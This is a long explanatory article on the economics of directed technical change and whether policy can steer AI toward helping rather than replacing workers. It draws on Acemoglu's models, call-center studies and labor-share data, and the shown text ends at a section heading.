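# Directed technical change and the claim that AI's course is a policy choice

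## What it means to say that AI's course is a policy choice

Directed technical change is the economic theory that inventors choose which kinds of technology to improve in response to prices, market size, research costs and government policy. Several well-known economists, including Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and David Autor of MIT and Mariana Mazzucato of University College London, have applied this theory or similar arguments to artificial intelligence (AI). They claim that what AI does to work, and how quickly, depends on taxes, subsidies, public investment and market rules, and so could be different. Other economists reply that governments cannot know or control how such a general technology will develop. Another reply is that competition between companies and between countries leaves little choice.

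### Two products for a call center

A software company can build a language model (a program trained on a large amount of text to produce text) into a product that answers customers' billing questions by chat, so that an employer no longer needs the worker who answered them. The company can also put the same model in a panel beside the worker's chat window, where it drafts replies and the worker decides what to send. Both kinds of product exist, and OpenAI has supplied models for both.

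Klarna, a Swedish payments company, chose to replace human customer service agents with AI. OpenAI's *Klarna*, a promotional account of the project, reports that in its first month the AI assistant handled 2.3 million conversations, two thirds of Klarna's customer service chats, and did the work of 700 full-time agents. According to OODA Loop's *Klarna CEO*, the company later announced that it would hire human agents after all, though its chief executive denied any retreat from AI.

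There is better evidence for the helping kind. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) followed 5,172 support agents at a large business-software company as it gave them, in stages, a tool that runs on GPT-3, a model far weaker than today's. Agents with the tool resolved 15 percent more problems an hour. The less skilled gained 30 percent, while the most skilled gained little and had slightly worse conversations. The gains were largest on fairly rare problems, where agents have little experience to draw on. Agents kept some of the improvement when the tool was down, so they had evidently learned something. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at the Chinese retailer Alibaba, found less encouraging results. Conversations improved, but agents were no better at resolving customers' problems, and the tool somewhat disrupted the work of the best agents.

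The contrast is less sharp than it looks, because if every agent resolves 15 percent more problems and the number of problems stays the same, the employer needs about 13 percent fewer agents. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on wages or total hiring, and they leave open whether firms will respond by hiring more novices or by developing systems that don't need them.

Employers' practices vary a lot. In a Gartner (2026) survey of 321 heads of customer service, 85 percent were widening their agents' duties, while 31 percent had laid off agents because of AI or planned to by early 2027. *AI's effect on customer service headcount* (Gibson, 2026) reports a newer Gartner survey in which 21 percent of 275 leaders had cut agents because of AI, by an average of 16.7 percent. Some cuts are much deeper. Salesforce went from about 9,000 support staff to about 5,000, according to Customer Experience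 Dive. The industry-wide trend is also unclear. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* puts worldwide employment 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak, whereas *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* (Rogelberg) describes overseas call centers as still growing fast.

Firms that can buy much the same models use them differently, so the model alone does not determine how it is used. This is far from enough to show that policy does.

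### The basic terms

Klarna's assistant is an example of automation, the use of machines or software for tasks that people did before. New tasks are work that did not exist before a technology and that calls for human skill. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, illustrate the difference with electricians. A robot that installs cable would automate part of their job; fiber optics and computer networks gave them things to install that no electrician had ever installed. (The helping tool in the call center is mostly neither. It lets novices do what experienced agents already did.)

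The balance between automation and new tasks affects the labor share, the part of income that goes to workers rather than owners of capital. Automation lowers the labor share in the industry where it happens, even if the remaining workers get a raise, because machines do more of the work. New tasks raise it. Acemoglu and colleagues report that the American labor share fell from 58 to 52 percent of national income between 1981 and 2016, and from 74 to 46 percent in manufacturing. Yet it had risen over the first eight decades of the twentieth century, when machines were also spreading. They attribute that rise to new tasks. More than six in ten American workers in 2018 had specialties that did not exist in 1940.

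A falling labor share does not by itself show that anything has gone wrong. Economists look for a market failure, a case in which private incentives lead to a worse result for society than an available alternative. Acemoglu and colleagues describe one that fits the call center well. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a team of agents costs $70 an hour in wages, though its members could earn (and produce) only $55 elsewhere, and that software that does the same job costs $60. The firm saves $10 by switching, but society spends $60 worth of resources to free up labor worth $55, a loss of $5. Economists who speak of a labor-replacing bias in AI mean this kind of tilt toward more automation than would be best for society.

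Such a tilt can last because of path dependence, which means that past investment in one kind of technology tends to make more of the same kind profitable. A company that has spent years learning to build automation software and sell it to cost-cutting managers will find its next automation product easier to build and sell than a tool for a purpose it has never tried.

The direction of technology means which tasks, skills or inputs new technology makes more productive or replaces. The pace of AI means how fast its capabilities advance and spread. Direction covers how technology is used as well as what is invented, and similar technologies can be used in different ways. Acemoglu and colleagues compare an AI assistant that coaches cleaners through their jobs with the app Amazon uses to direct and dismiss its delivery drivers. They guess that the two tools differ little as technology. The difference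 is in what the employer wants from them, which labor law might change but a research grant will not.

### Three claims that people run together

Someone who says that AI's course is a policy choice may mean that policy influences the direction of AI, that policy influences its pace, or that present policy favors replacing workers. They often mean all three, but each could be true while the others are false.

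Even if competition fixed how much companies spend on AI and how fast their models improve, policy could still influence the direction of AI. American governments pay for 92 percent of spending on primary and secondary schools, and a buyer that large can ask for software that helps teachers instead of replacing them. The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders hold a similar view. In *Separating AI’s Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems*, they imagine an AI assistant for doctors. It could free a doctor to spend longer with each patient, or the managers of the practice could give her five times as many patients and fire four of her colleagues. They write that the outcome depends on market incentives, not technology. But they do not want AI to slow down, and they regard pledges to scale back its use as futile.

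A moratorium on new data centers would change the pace of AI but not its direction, at least if it held back all uses equally. The product that replaces the call-center agent and the product that helps her would both arrive later. Governments can also speed up technological change. As an example of government shaping technology, Acemoglu and colleagues cite a 2009 law under which the United States paid hospitals to adopt electronic health records. The share of hospitals with such records rose from about 10 percent to nearly all of them in less than a decade, but this was mainly the faster spread of a technology that already existed.

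The claim that present policy favors replacing workers is about the current rules, and it could be true even if those rules had no effect on AI's direction. According to Acemoglu and colleagues, the American tax code puts a much heavier burden on a firm that hires people than on one that invests in algorithms to automate their work. If they are right, but inventors ignore taxes and pursue whatever is scientifically within reach, and firms would have bought the software anyway, then the rules favor replacement but affect only who pays how much tax. Policy could also strongly influence AI's direction and favor workers. Licensing laws, for example, reserve many medical and legal tasks for people with the right credential, and a country with strict licensing and low taxes on wages could have too little automation.

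Evidence for one version of the claim does not necessarily support another. A study showing that taxes change what firms invent provides little evidence about whether any government could slow the most advanced AI. Similarly, a finding that the tax code favors machines does not establish how much would change if Congress fixed it.

Policy can influence an outcome without choosing it. Child benefits influence how many children people have, but no government chooses its country's birth rate. Similarly, if a tax reform moved the share of AI research aimed at automation from 80 percent to 78 percent, it would have influenced the direction of AI, but it would be odd to say that the country had chosen that direction. To choose it, a government would need a measure with a large, foreseeable effect and the power to keep that measure in place when companies threaten to move or a rival country presses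 ahead. Policy still matters even if no government can pick the outcome, since taxes and subsidies can affect AI's direction whether or not the legislators who passed them had AI in mind.

### Hicks, Habakkuk and the case for inevitability

The oldest version of the theory does not involve government choice. In *The Theory of Wages* (1932), the British economist John Hicks remarked that when an input such as labor or capital becomes more expensive relative to others, people have a reason to invent, and their inventions tend to save on "a factor which has become relatively expensive." More expensive labor, for example, leads to labor-saving machines. *Localized and Biased Technologies* (Acemoglu 2014) traces the later history. Economists in the 1960s tried to turn Hicks's remark into a model but had trouble explaining why a profit-seeking firm would behave as their equations required. In 1969,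 Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz proposed that research improves the technique it is aimed at, and perhaps similar ones, but not distant ones, which gives a reason to expect path dependence. The modern theory dates from the late 1990s, when Acemoglu and others built models in which inventors have a monopoly on their inventions and can therefore profit from them. *Directed Technical Change in Labor and Environmental Economics* (Hémous and Olsen 2021) treats it as long settled among economists that the direction of innovation responds to incentives.

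The best-known historical application is the Habakkuk thesis, which the British economic historian John Habakkuk proposed in 1962 to explain why American manufacturers in the first half of the nineteenth century adopted machinery more eagerly than British ones. He argued that fertile land in America was so cheap and plentiful that workers could do well by farming, so factory owners had to pay high wages to attract them. Unskilled labor was especially expensive compared with Britain, and the owners looked for machines to do the simple operations. The federal government contributed by selling much of the land, but it did not do so to encourage better machinery.

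Economists have never fully agreed on the thesis. Critics, including the economic historian Peter Temin, answered that capital was also scarce in America and interest rates were high, so machines were expensive too. The thesis also combines a claim about direction (American inventions saved labor) with a claim about pace (American technology advanced faster), and theory gives less support to the second. Acemoglu points out in *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation* that standard growth models imply the reverse, that more workers encourage technological progress.

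The claim that AI's course is a policy choice opposes technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt to the result. Some evidence supports determinism. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone at the US patent office on the same day in 1876, and such coincidences suggest that once the necessary knowledge exists, somebody will take the next step whatever the government does. They are weaker evidence about how people will use the invention, or which of several possible next steps will come first. Schneier and Sanders cite Apertus, a language model that Swiss public institutions built with licensed data and hydropower, as proof that AI can develop differently. Apertus proves that someone can build such a model, but not that it could replace commercial ones.

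### The positions, and the stake for AI safety

Few people in the current dispute are strict determinists. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson argue that the market invests too little in pro-worker AI, which makes human skills and expertise more valuable, and that government should redirect the market. Mazzucato argues that the state, as an investor in the technology, should set the market's goals and terms instead of only repairing its failures. Skeptics argue that governments cannot choose AI's direction, either because nobody can say what pro-worker AI is (Gans, in *wtf is pro worker ai*) or because AI's effects on jobs result from millions of business decisions (AEI's *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026)). The remaining position is that competition decides AI's direction, since any company or country that holds back will lose ground to one that does not.

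For people who worry about catastrophe from AI, such as humanity losing control of systems more capable than itself, the question matters mainly because of pace. Many plans for lowering that risk assume a commercial race in which each frontier lab (a company that builds the most capable models) expects to lose money, staff or influence if it slows down alone, so safety work has to fit into whatever time the race allows. If policy can change the pace, those plans forgo extra time that might have been available. If it cannot, campaigns to slow AI use up effort that could have gone into safeguards, and restraint by careful companies may only let careless ones take the lead.

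For people worried about catastrophe, the direction of AI development matters in a less straightforward way. Software that replaces a worker has to act without much supervision, so a shift toward tools that leave decisions to a person might weaken demand for autonomous systems. It might also do very little, because a company can build a helpful assistant on top of a dangerous model. The tax treatment of workers and machines, which is central for a labor economist, hardly bears on catastrophe unless changing it would also change what the frontier labs build or how fast they build it.

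## How profit incentives steer invention

Taxes and subsidies can change what companies build only if inventors think about money when they choose what to work on. *Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu 2002) set out what became the standard model of that choice. The model has two inputs, labor (L) and a second input (Z) that can stand for capital or skilled labor. In this section, Z is college graduates and L is all other workers.

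Graduates make one kind of good, other workers make another, and buyers want some of both. Each group uses its own machines, meaning any tools, including software. Inventors choose which group to invent for. A successful inventor gets a permanent patent on her machine and sells the machine for more than it costs to make. Anyone can take up inventing, so investment goes to whichever kind of research is more profitable.

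The profit from a machine designed for graduates depends partly on the price of the goods that graduates make. If graduates are scarce, those goods are expensive, and firms will pay more for a machine that helps produce them. This price effect favors inventions for the scarce input. Profit also depends on how many graduates there are to use the machine, and this market-size effect favors inventions for the abundant input.

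An increase in the number of graduates therefore both encourages and discourages the invention of technology for them, because inventors have more customers but the goods those customers make become cheaper. Which effect is stronger depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is 2 and technology stays the same, a 1 percent rise in graduates' relative pay leads employers to use about 2 percent fewer of them relative to other workers. Economists call the inputs substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

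Let N_Z and N_L be the number of kinds of machine that inventors have developed for each group, and V_Z and V_L the value of a patent on one more. Putting the two effects together gives

$$\frac{V_Z}{V_L} \;\propto\; \left(\frac{N_Z}{N_L}\right)^{-1/\sigma}\left(\frac{Z}{L}\right)^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}$$

The exponent on technology is negative because when graduates have more machines, they produce more, their goods become cheaper, and another machine for them will earn less. This keeps research from going entirely into machines for one group of workers.

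Let η (eta) be the relative productivity of research spending, meaning the number of new machines for graduates that a dollar of research yields, divided by the number of new machines for other workers that a dollar yields. In the long run a dollar has to earn the same on both sides, or inventors would move. So V_Z/V_L must equal 1/η. Solving for technology, and then for relative pay w_Z/w_L, gives

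$$\frac{N_Z}{N_L} = \eta^{\sigma}\left(\frac{Z}{L}\right)^{\sigma-1} \qquad\qquad \frac{w_Z}{w_L} = \eta^{\sigma-1}\left(\frac{Z}{L}\right)^{\sigma-2}$$

Both formulas leave out a constant for how much buyers prefer one good to the other. Acemoglu (2024) derives the same two results, with H in place of Z, in *14.452 Economic Growth*, his lecture slides for an MIT course.

### Doubling the graduates, then doubling the subsidy

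The table shows what happens to technology and pay, as multiples of their starting values, when Z/L doubles and when η doubles.

| | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.5 | σ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z/L doubles: relative pay before technology adjusts | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| Z/L doubles: relative technology in the long run | 0.71 | 1.41 | 4 |
| Z/L doubles: relative pay in the long run | 0.35 | 0.71 | 2 |
| η doubles: relative technology in the long run | 1.41 | 2.83 | 8 |
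| η doubles: relative pay in the long run | 0.71 | 1.41 | 4 |

If σ = 3 and the number of graduates doubles relative to other workers, graduates' relative pay at first falls by 21 percent, because more of them are competing for jobs and the machines have not changed. Inventors then respond to the larger market by creating more machines for graduates to use. In the long run, the ratio of graduates' machines to other workers' machines quadruples, and graduates' relative pay rises to twice its level before their numbers grew.

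At σ = 1.5, relative pay first falls by 37 percent. Technology then shifts by only 41 percent, and pay recovers to 29 percent below its starting point. Pay ends up above its starting point only if σ is greater than 2, where the exponent on Z/L in the pay formula becomes positive. According to Acemoglu's slides, most estimates for skilled and unskilled workers lie between 1.4 and 2, so that outcome requires a value slightly above the usual range. He suggests that this result might explain why the American college premium fell when the number of graduates surged in the 1970s and then rose sharply in the 1980s. If σ is below 2, the model can account for a partial recovery but not for a premium higher than the original one, so something else must also have favored graduates.

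With complements (σ = 0.5), inventors respond to the extra graduates by making more machines for other workers. This still helps graduates, whose relative pay is 0.35 of its old value instead of the 0.25 it would be without the new machines. The machines increase the output of other workers' goods, which makes graduates' goods relatively scarce. In this model, technical change favors the input that has become more abundant, whatever σ is. The case of complements is also close to what Hicks had in mind, since inventors work hardest to make the scarcer input go further.

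Suppose the government pays half the cost of research on machines for graduates. Each dollar of an inventor's own money then buys twice as much of that research, which has the same effect on her incentives as doubling η. Inventors move into the subsidized field until a new machine for graduates is worth half as much as before, relative to one for other workers. How much the subsidy shifts technology depends on σ. If the two groups are close substitutes (σ = 3), buyers readily switch to the goods that graduates make, so the prices of those goods fall slowly, and technology for graduates must grow eightfold relative to technology for other workers before the relative value of a new machine halves. At σ = 1.5 prices fall faster, and a 2.83-fold increase is enough.

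The last line of the table has an awkward implication for anyone who wants to use research subsidies to help workers. If σ is below 1, subsidizing machines for graduates lowers their relative pay. Read Z as labor and L as capital, and a subsidy for tools that make workers more productive would reduce what workers earn relative to the owners of capital, though not necessarily what they earn in absolute terms. Making an input more productive is different from making employers want more of it. (The task model that Acemoglu and his coauthors use for automation treats the two separately.)

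The subsidy also has to be permanent. In the basic model, having many machines for graduates does not make it easier to invent the next one. If the government withdraws the subsidy, graduates have more machines than would be profitable to invent without it, and inventors work only on machines for other workers until the ratio of the two kinds of machines returns to its old level.

### When a temporary subsidy is enough

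A temporary subsidy can do more if research builds on earlier research of the same kind. *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) models this for clean and dirty technology, such as renewable energy and fossil fuels. Each scientist in the model chooses one of the two fields. If she succeeds, she improves an existing machine by a fixed percentage, so an advance is worth more in the field where the machines are already better. The paper calls this the direct productivity effect, and it influences her choice along with the price and market-size effects.

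In this paper, ε (epsilon) is the elasticity of substitution between clean and dirty inputs. Suppose that the two are substitutes (ε above 1) and that dirty technology starts well ahead. Scientists then earn more by improving dirty machines, and their improvements widen dirty technology's lead and make dirty research even more attractive. Without intervention, clean technology never advances, and dirty production grows without limit and eventually destroys the environment.

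A hypothetical example shows how a subsidy breaks the cycle. Suppose clean machines are half as productive as dirty ones, research is equally likely to succeed in both fields, and machines account for a third of production costs. If ε is 3, clean research earns only about 40 percent as much as dirty research, so the government has to raise the profits from clean research by about 150 percent to attract scientists. All the scientists then switch to clean research, and dirty technology stops improving. If clean technology improves by 2 percent a year, it catches up in 35 years. After that the subsidy can end, because clean research is more profitable and clean technology's lead will keep growing without it.

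Waiting makes this more expensive. If the government does nothing for ten years while dirty technology improves by 2 percent a year, the subsidy must last 45 years instead of 35. A larger gap between clean and dirty technology means a longer transition, and the economy grows more slowly during the transition because scientists are improving machines that are not yet the best available.

A large enough temporary subsidy permanently redirects research to clean technology whenever ε is above 1, but this may not prevent the disaster. Better clean technology makes the whole economy richer, including the producers of dirty goods, who can then afford more machines. If ε is at least 1.5 (the threshold when machines are a third of costs), users switch to clean inputs fast enough to stop dirty production from growing, and the environment survives if it was initially in good enough condition. If ε is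 1.2, dirty production keeps growing by about 0.4 percent a year even though nobody is improving dirty machines any more. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that regulation has to be permanent in that case.

When the inputs are complements (ε below 1), a temporary subsidy redirects research only while it lasts. Users need both inputs, so the less advanced one is the bottleneck and scientists choose to work on it. Clean technology catches up without a subsidy, and research then goes to both fields in fixed proportions. Since the economy cannot grow without more of the dirty input, the only way to avoid disaster is to stop growth.

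Even in the favorable case, the best policy in the model combines a research subsidy with a pollution tax. The tax alone would discourage dirty research, but a tax high enough to work without the subsidy would cut current production more than necessary.

Whether the market would keep developing AI tools that help workers after a few years of subsidies depends on how strongly research builds on its own past. A later and more general model, in Acemoglu's *Distorted Innovation* (2023), represents this with a number, δ (delta). If δ is 0, a field's past advances give it no special advantage. If δ is close to 1, each field builds almost entirely on its own earlier work, as in the clean and dirty model. A temporary push has permanent effects only if δ times σ is greater than 1. Below that, the falling price of whatever inventors have recently improved outweighs the advantage of experience, and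 the old balance returns.

Acemoglu estimates δ and σ from patents. For automation compared with other technology in 66 countries between 1986 and 2015, δ is 0.23 and σ is 1.69, so their product is about 0.4. For clean and dirty car technology, the product is about 0.5, also well below 1. These estimates are uncertain and come from industrial technology and car engines, but if similar values hold for AI, subsidies for helpful tools would have to continue indefinitely.

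However, path dependence would make a permanent subsidy more powerful. In this model the exponent on η is σ/(1 − δσ) instead of σ. With Acemoglu's automation estimates, doubling η would multiply relative technology by about seven, compared with a little over three without path dependence.

Donald (2023), in *Spillovers and the Direction of Innovation*, shows that the size and speed of a shift in technology depend on substitution and on the whole network of knowledge flows between fields. These flows are probably large in AI, because a tool that drafts a call-center agent's replies and one that replaces her can run on the same language model. A company that specializes in one should be able to switch to the other fairly easily, which reduces the risk of getting stuck with the wrong kind. But public money for the tool that helps the agent may well also improve the one that replaces her.

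### Why the market's direction can be wrong

*Distorted Innovation* lists several reasons why an invention's earnings can differ from its value to society. Some technologies harm bystanders, as fossil fuels do. Some have a higher markup, the margin of price over cost, and so attract more research than their usefulness justifies. Researchers may prefer problems that bring prestige. Society may care about inequality, which inventors have no reason to consider. Firms may fail to coordinate on a better technology that would be profitable only if many adopted it together.

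Acemoglu works out the effects of harm to bystanders and of markups. Let n be the ratio of technology 2 to technology 1, µ the markup on each and τ (tau) the harm that each does to people outside the market, as a share of its benefit. The best ratio compares with the market's like this:

$$\frac{n_{\text{best}}}{n_{\text{market}}} = \left[\frac{\mu_1}{\mu_2}\cdot\frac{1+\mu_2}{1+\mu_1}\cdot\frac{1-\tau_2}{1-\tau_1}\right]^{\sigma/(1-\delta\sigma)}$$

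Medicine illustrates the effect of markups. He roughly estimates markups of 46 percent on technologies that prevent disease and 170 percent on those that treat it. With the bracketed term at about 0.5 and the exponent at about 1.2, the best ratio of treatment technology to prevention technology would be 43 percent of the actual one. One of his examples is a melanoma drug that cost $120,000 per course and extended life by about four months.

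For automation, he assumes equal markups, so the distortion comes from wages. Workers who lose their jobs later earn about 15 percent less, which he takes as a sign that their old wages were above what their time was worth elsewhere. This is the same gap as in the call-center example. Combining the 15 percent with an estimate of how many jobs industrial robots eliminate, he calculates a harm of 7 percent. Raising 0.93 (1 minus the harm) to the exponent, about 2.8, gives 0.82, so the best ratio of automation technology to other technology is 18 percent lower than the market's.

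The loss to society from this is about 1 percent of consumption. That is a lot of money, but it is modest for a problem often described as a wrong turn in the history of technology. If only half of workers earn such a wage premium, the best ratio is 9 percent below the market's and the loss falls to 0.2 percent. The loss falls so steeply because small departures from the best split of research do little harm.

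The result is also sensitive to path dependence. If δσ were 0.9 instead of 0.4, with the same σ and 7 percent harm, the best ratio would be only 29 percent of the market's. In Acemoglu's checks, that figure ranges from 34 to 82 percent across different versions of the regression, and he asks readers to treat all these figures with "ample caution."

Acemoglu's estimate also leaves out the reason he and others most often give for a bias toward automation in AI, which is that many researchers regard matching human performance as the field's great prize. In the model, this would mean that researchers overrate η for automation or gain extra reputation from it. Acemoglu thinks this may be happening, but he leaves open whether the bias exists, what would cause it, and whether a government could detect it.

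### How well AI fits

The 2002 model has two inputs, and every invention serves one or the other, but it is hard to say which one a language model serves. Even within a single job, the support tool that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied helped novices far more than experts. Koren, Bárány and Wohak (2026) argue in *The Directions of Technical Change* that the question of how AI affects labor is "ill-posed" until someone specifies the tool, the tasks and the workers.

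In Koren and colleagues' alternative model, a job calls for a mix of many tasks, and an AI tool does some of them well and others badly. The worker has to spend part of her day supervising it. A tool is worth using only if an hour of supervising it produces more of its mix of tasks than she could produce in an hour alone, and only if her job is short of those tasks. A program that writes code quickly does little for an engineer who spends the day waiting for other people's decisions. The same tool can therefore be valuable to one person and useless to a colleague, and a small improvement can suddenly make it worthwhile for many workers. The model complicates Acemoglu's but doesn't replace it, because it takes the tools as given and explains only who will use an invention, not why anyone chose to invent it.

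Profit may also be too narrow an explanation for the direction of invention. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) points out that economic models treat the direction of technology as a response to prices or policy and seldom look at publication norms, leaderboards and the design of benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare AI models. If a benchmark gives credit only for what an AI model does alone, researchers who want a high score have little reason to make it work well with people. This could tilt AI toward automation even without any distortion in prices. The tilt could also be cheaper to correct than a price distortion, since a funder can pay for a different benchmark without changing the tax code.

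Another difficulty is that the basic model has only one long-run outcome for a given set of prices and policies. Acemoglu attributes this to the simple equations he chose, and recent work on AI shows that other equations can produce more than one. In *The Reverse Big Push* (2026), a firm can automate or equip its staff with AI, and the more profitable choice depends on what other firms do. If most firms keep their workers, those workers have wages to spend, so markets are large and equipping staff is more profitable. If most firms automate, demand is low, and automation is safer because it takes fewer sales to break even. Either situation can sustain itself, and firms' expectations help determine which one occurs. A government might therefore change the outcome by convincing firms that their rivals will keep hiring, a policy option that the 2002 model does not include.

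*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) also starts from workers' spending but reaches a bleaker result. A firm that automates keeps the savings on wages, while the lost spending of its former workers falls partly on other firms, so firms automate too much. Better AI makes the problem worse. Each firm hopes to use it to take customers from its rivals, but all of them do the same and total spending does not grow. In this model, the efficient amount of automation stays the same however good AI becomes. That result is hard to believe, and it follows from a welfare measure that counts flows of money and so misses much of what people gain when prices fall.

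None of these models is much use for judging whether policy could slow AI down. *Distorted Innovation* and the clean and dirty model both hold the number of scientists constant, so a subsidy moves scientists from one field to another without adding any. That assumption is convenient for studying the direction of research, but it also builds in an answer about the pace.

### From a possible distortion to a better policy

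The theory of directed technical change explains why inventors might favor automation, but not whether they favor it too much. A shift of research toward automation may be just what a country needs if its workforce is aging and labor is becoming scarce. Showing that the present direction of AI is wrong would require measuring a specific harm that buyers and sellers ignore and comparing it with any benefits they ignore. Acemoglu's 7 percent figure is an attempt to do this for robots. A figure for language models might be larger, since they can do so many kinds of work, or smaller, if the people they displace find equally good jobs more easily than factory workers did.

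A government would not necessarily choose better than the market. *Distorted Innovation* assumes a planner who knows every number in the formula and assigns scientists to fields directly. Actual governments have to estimate those numbers, with help from companies that have a stake in the result. Acemoglu accepts that officials could do worse than the market. He thinks private firms are the best judges of which inventions are promising, and he wants governments to correct only distortions they can measure without superior technical knowledge, such as pollution or a gap in markups. This limit is sensible, but it excludes much of what critics of AI would like to change. Nobody has yet measured how far researchers' ambitions distort the field, and a tool's effect on workers is hard to classify even after firms have started using it.

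Path dependence increases the harm a mistaken subsidy can do. If δσ is above 1, a few years of subsidies can permanently redirect an industry toward a worse technology as easily as toward a better one. If it is below 1, the harm from a mistaken subsidy lasts only a limited time after the subsidy ends, but the benefits of a well-chosen one also fade, so its supporters have to defend it again in every budget.

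## The case of Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson for redirecting AI toward workers

Acemoglu uses a second model to explain why workers should care which of two fields inventors choose, since a model of that choice alone does not explain it. He developed the second model with the economist Pascual Restrepo. It treats production as a set of tasks and traces how automation and new tasks change the labor share. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson base their proposals for AI on it.

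### Tasks and the labor share

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018), in *The Race between Man and Machine*, line up tasks from oldest to newest and assume that people are better, relative to machines, at the newer ones. The line has length 1 and its newest end is N. Machines do everything up to a point I, and people do the rest. In the simplest version, buyers spend the same amount on every task, so the labor share is the fraction of tasks that people do:

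$$s_L = N - I$$

Suppose people do 60 of 100 tasks, so the labor share is 0.60. If machines take over five more, I rises and the labor share falls to 0.55. New tasks raise N instead. Each one replaces an old task that a machine was doing, so five new tasks for people bring the labor share back to 0.60. A tool that only makes people faster at their 60 tasks doesn't change the labor share.

Average pay equals output per worker times the labor share:

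$$w = \frac{Y}{L}\, s_L$$

If each worker produces $100,000 a year and the labor share is 0.60, average pay is $60,000. If the share falls to 0.55, average pay falls to $55,000. Output per worker would then have to rise by about 9 percent (0.60/0.55 = 1.091) to bring average pay back to $60,000.

Whether automating five tasks raises output that much depends on how much cheaper the machines are than the people they replace. With the number of workers and the amount of capital fixed, the simple model gives these results:

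| Saving on the five automated tasks | Output per worker | Average pay |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | +0.5 percent | −7.8 percent |
| 30 percent | +1.8 percent | −6.7 percent |
| 60 percent | +4.7 percent | −4.0 percent |
| 90 percent | +12.2 percent | +2.9 percent |

Pay is unchanged when the machines are 82 percent cheaper. The top rows show what Acemoglu and Restrepo call so-so automation, which displaces workers but raises productivity little. One example is a supermarket's self-checkout machine, which leaves the scanning to the customer. In this model, machines that raise productivity a little hurt pay more than machines that raise it a lot.

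The table's results depend heavily on the assumption that the amount of capital is fixed. If cheaper production attracts investment until capital earns no more than it did before, the whole gain goes to workers. Average pay is then higher in every row, even though the labor share stays at 0.55. So-so automation therefore threatens pay mainly while investment catches up, or when displaced workers cannot do the jobs that remain.

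The full 2018 model also lets inventors choose between automation and new tasks, and a shift toward automation tends to correct itself. Automation makes labor cheaper relative to machines, so the next machine saves less money and the next new task for people becomes more profitable. Unless capital is so cheap that machines end up doing everything, the two kinds of invention advance at the same rate in the long run. Anyone who wants the government to step in has to explain what prevents or distorts this correction.

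### Is automation really lowering the labor share?

In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) looked for the two forces in American data. They concluded that over the preceding three decades automation had displaced workers faster than before, especially in manufacturing, while the creation of new tasks and productivity growth had both slowed. They inferred this from industry-level data, without observing tasks directly. Acemoglu now says that their measures of new tasks were not very good and that Autor's later ones are much better.

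He made that remark in *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite* (2026), an interview for Conversations with Tyler by the economist Tyler Cowen, who doubts that there is much to explain. Cowen cited a new study of France in which automation did not lower the labor share. He added that the American labor share has fallen only from 62 to 60 percent if the stock that companies give employees is counted as pay. He also asked for an example since the Second World War of automation lowering wages overall in a rich country.

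Acemoglu answered that evidence from individual firms and industries shows very clearly that automation lowers the labor share there, though not necessarily the wage. He granted that the effect on whole economies is more complicated, because some firms and industries grow at the expense of others. He said national wage figures can't isolate the effect of automation, since new tasks were appearing in the same years. He and Restrepo found that in the places that adopted the most industrial robots, pay fell for the workers whose welding and painting the robots took over, and for the local labor markets as a whole.

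This answer is good on the narrow point, but Cowen still has a point. Nobody can observe an American economy that automated just as much but created no new tasks, so the claim that automation alone would have impoverished workers rests on the model and on local evidence. Local evidence is limited because a town can lose from robots while car buyers elsewhere gain.

### Weavers, factories and *Power and Progress*

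In their book *Power and Progress* (2023), Acemoglu and Johnson dispute the belief that rising productivity raises wages by itself, which they call the productivity bandwagon. The belief confuses average output per worker with the output one more worker would add. In an invented example, a factory needs 100 people to make 1,000 shirts a day, until new machines let 10 people make the same number. Output per worker rises tenfold, but if an eleventh worker would add almost nothing, the owner has no reason to hire one or raise pay to attract one. Even where more workers would be useful, employers share the gains only if workers can bargain or take jobs elsewhere.

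Their best-known historical case is the British cotton industry. Machines such as the spinning jenny automated spinning in the eighteenth century, and cheap yarn helped weavers by increasing demand for their work. Then factories automated weaving too, and weavers' earnings fell by two thirds in the early decades of the nineteenth century. Acemoglu and colleagues stress that the mills did not need the weavers' skill and hired children and unmarried women for work that almost anyone could do, in dangerous conditions and for low pay.

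British wages did eventually rise, so a defender of the bandwagon can cite the same history. Acemoglu and Johnson reply that the rise came decades late and resulted from new tasks, such as technical work in new industries, railway jobs and clerical work. Both accounts fit the dates. But the weavers' experience clearly refutes the idea that people who lose their livelihoods to a machine will share in the gains soon enough to matter to them.

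The labor share in American manufacturing fell from 74 to 46 percent between 1981 and 2016. Workers therefore got a much smaller part of what factories produced, but they were not necessarily paid less. Average pay would have kept its value in manufactured goods if output per worker had risen by 61 percent over the period, a modest rate of about 1.4 percent a year.

The last century also gives grounds for optimism, because automation did not drive the labor share toward zero. Rich countries use far more machines than poor ones, yet their labor shares are higher. In 2020, labor received about 60 percent of output in Northern America and 52 percent in sub-Saharan Africa, on a different measure from the manufacturing figures. Acemoglu and colleagues again credit new tasks, and give relatively little weight to jobs designing and maintaining machines.

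But new tasks do not always go to the people who lost the old ones. Between 1940 and 1980, new kinds of work appeared in much the same occupations as existing work, including skilled factory jobs and office jobs such as stenography. After 1980, automation mostly affected factory and clerical workers, while much of the new work was professional, technical or managerial and required more education. A policy that succeeded in creating new tasks could repeat the post-1980 pattern.

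*Power and Progress* and the task model both leave room for choice. In Conversations with Tyler, Acemoglu gives the example of the car industry, where Japanese, South Korean and, to some extent, German manufacturers redesigned jobs around their robots and created many new tasks, while American manufacturers did not. If he is right, the same robots had different effects on workers, and someone could have chosen otherwise in Detroit, though not necessarily a government.

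### Five kinds of technology

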